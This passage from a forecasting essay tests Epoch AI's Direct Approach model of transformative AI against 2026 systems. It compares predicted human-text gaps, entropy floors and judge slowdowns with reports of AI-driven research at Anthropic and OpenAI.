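The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year and algorithmic efficiency to grow by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Adding 0.17 orders for hardware gives about 0.3 to 0.4 orders a year, so under their forecasts a 0.1-nat change in the assumed entropy floor would have moved the arrival date by six to nine years from the start. Training costs have actually been growing by about 250 percent a year. Hadshar notes that the dates derived from these forecasts don't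 represent the forecasters' own views. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI less than a 4 percent chance by 2070, although they defined it as a year of more than 15 percent growth in world output.

### Checking the model against 2026

The Direct Approach also predicts how many tokens a judge should need to identify an existing model. The table uses the original Chinchilla law.

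| Effective compute (FLOP) | Predicted gap (nats per token) | Tokens needed, slowdown 53.1 | Tokens needed, slowdown 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.101 | 1,200 | 230 |
| 10^28 | 0.050 | 2,500 | 460 |
| 10^29 | 0.035 | 3,500 | 660 |
| 10^34 (central target) | 0.0058 | 21,000 | 4,000 |

The top row ignores algorithmic progress and uses the physical compute of a large 2026 model. Anthropic said "most" of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. backslashN reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which does not lower pretraining loss, so the compute to use in the scaling law is somewhat lower.

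The middle rows account for improvements in algorithms since DeepMind's runs. Over four years, progress of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year multiplies effective compute by 40 to 150, and sixfold progress multiplies it by 1,300. A physical run of 10^26 FLOP therefore counts as roughly 10^28 to 10^29. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms rather than to more compute.

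The model predicts that a judge with the median slowdown would identify a 2026 system about halfway through a 5,600-token scientific paper. By the Direct Approach's standard, such a system is still five or six orders of magnitude short of doing science as well as a human expert.

Systems of about this size already do a good deal of research. Pachocki noted that OpenAI's recent models solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast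 on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

This is consistent with the Direct Approach, whose requirement is only an upper bound. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the problem, whether or not a human would have written the solution that way, so a model may be able to do research before it can closely imitate human writing. If AI becomes transformative at 10^29 effective FLOP, an upper bound of 10^34 would still be correct, though loose.

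#### What this says about the floor

Research ability at 10^29 FLOP shows only that the true requirement for that ability is no higher than 10^29. This is compatible with every floor that puts the upper bound above 10^29, so the early arrival of research ability doesn't imply that the floor is higher than 1.69, even though a higher floor would lower the requirement. The extra ability could come from a smaller gap to human text, from reinforcement learning, or from both.

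If models reached the bound on required compute without being transformative, the floor or another input would have to be wrong. With the median slowdown and k, and a refitted curve, the floor would have to be about 1.95 nats for the bound to be 10^28 FLOP, and about 1.91 for it to be 10^29. The highest floor that anyone has fitted to DeepMind's runs with the Chinchilla formula is 1.91, so this test would rule out almost no floors that the training runs hadn't already made doubtful.

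The evidence is weaker still for floors in the plausible range. Under the arrival rule that Epoch AI uses for its update, a year with models at 10^28.5 effective FLOP has a 98 percent chance of passing without transformative AI if the floor is 1.7, and a 90 percent chance if it is 1.8. A year without it would therefore favour the lower floor by odds of only 1.09 to 1. It also isn't obvious that such a year has passed. Epoch AI defines transformative AI by the change it would cause if people deployed it widely, so it could exist for some time before its economic effects were visible.

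The same evidence is more informative about the judge. If the goal is to pass as human for the length of one paper and the original scaling law is right, a judge's slowdown above about 120 would mean 10^28 FLOP was already enough. For 10^29 FLOP, the cutoff is about 85. Epoch AI's staff put a substantial probability on values that high, with an 85th percentile of 290, so a forecaster who is sure that current systems aren't transformative should lower the estimated slowdown or require a longer text.

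Measuring how much text judges need to identify a 2026 model would test the floor more directly, provided they read output from the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning changes its style. At 10^28 effective FLOP, the refitted curves predict a gap of 0.053 nats if the floor is 1.7 and 0.027 if it is 1.8. With a slowdown of 53, judges would need about 2,300 tokens in the first case and 4,400 in the second. To tell the two floors apart this way, researchers would have to know the slowdown to well within a factor of two, but the staff's 15th and 85th percentiles differ by a factor of 29.
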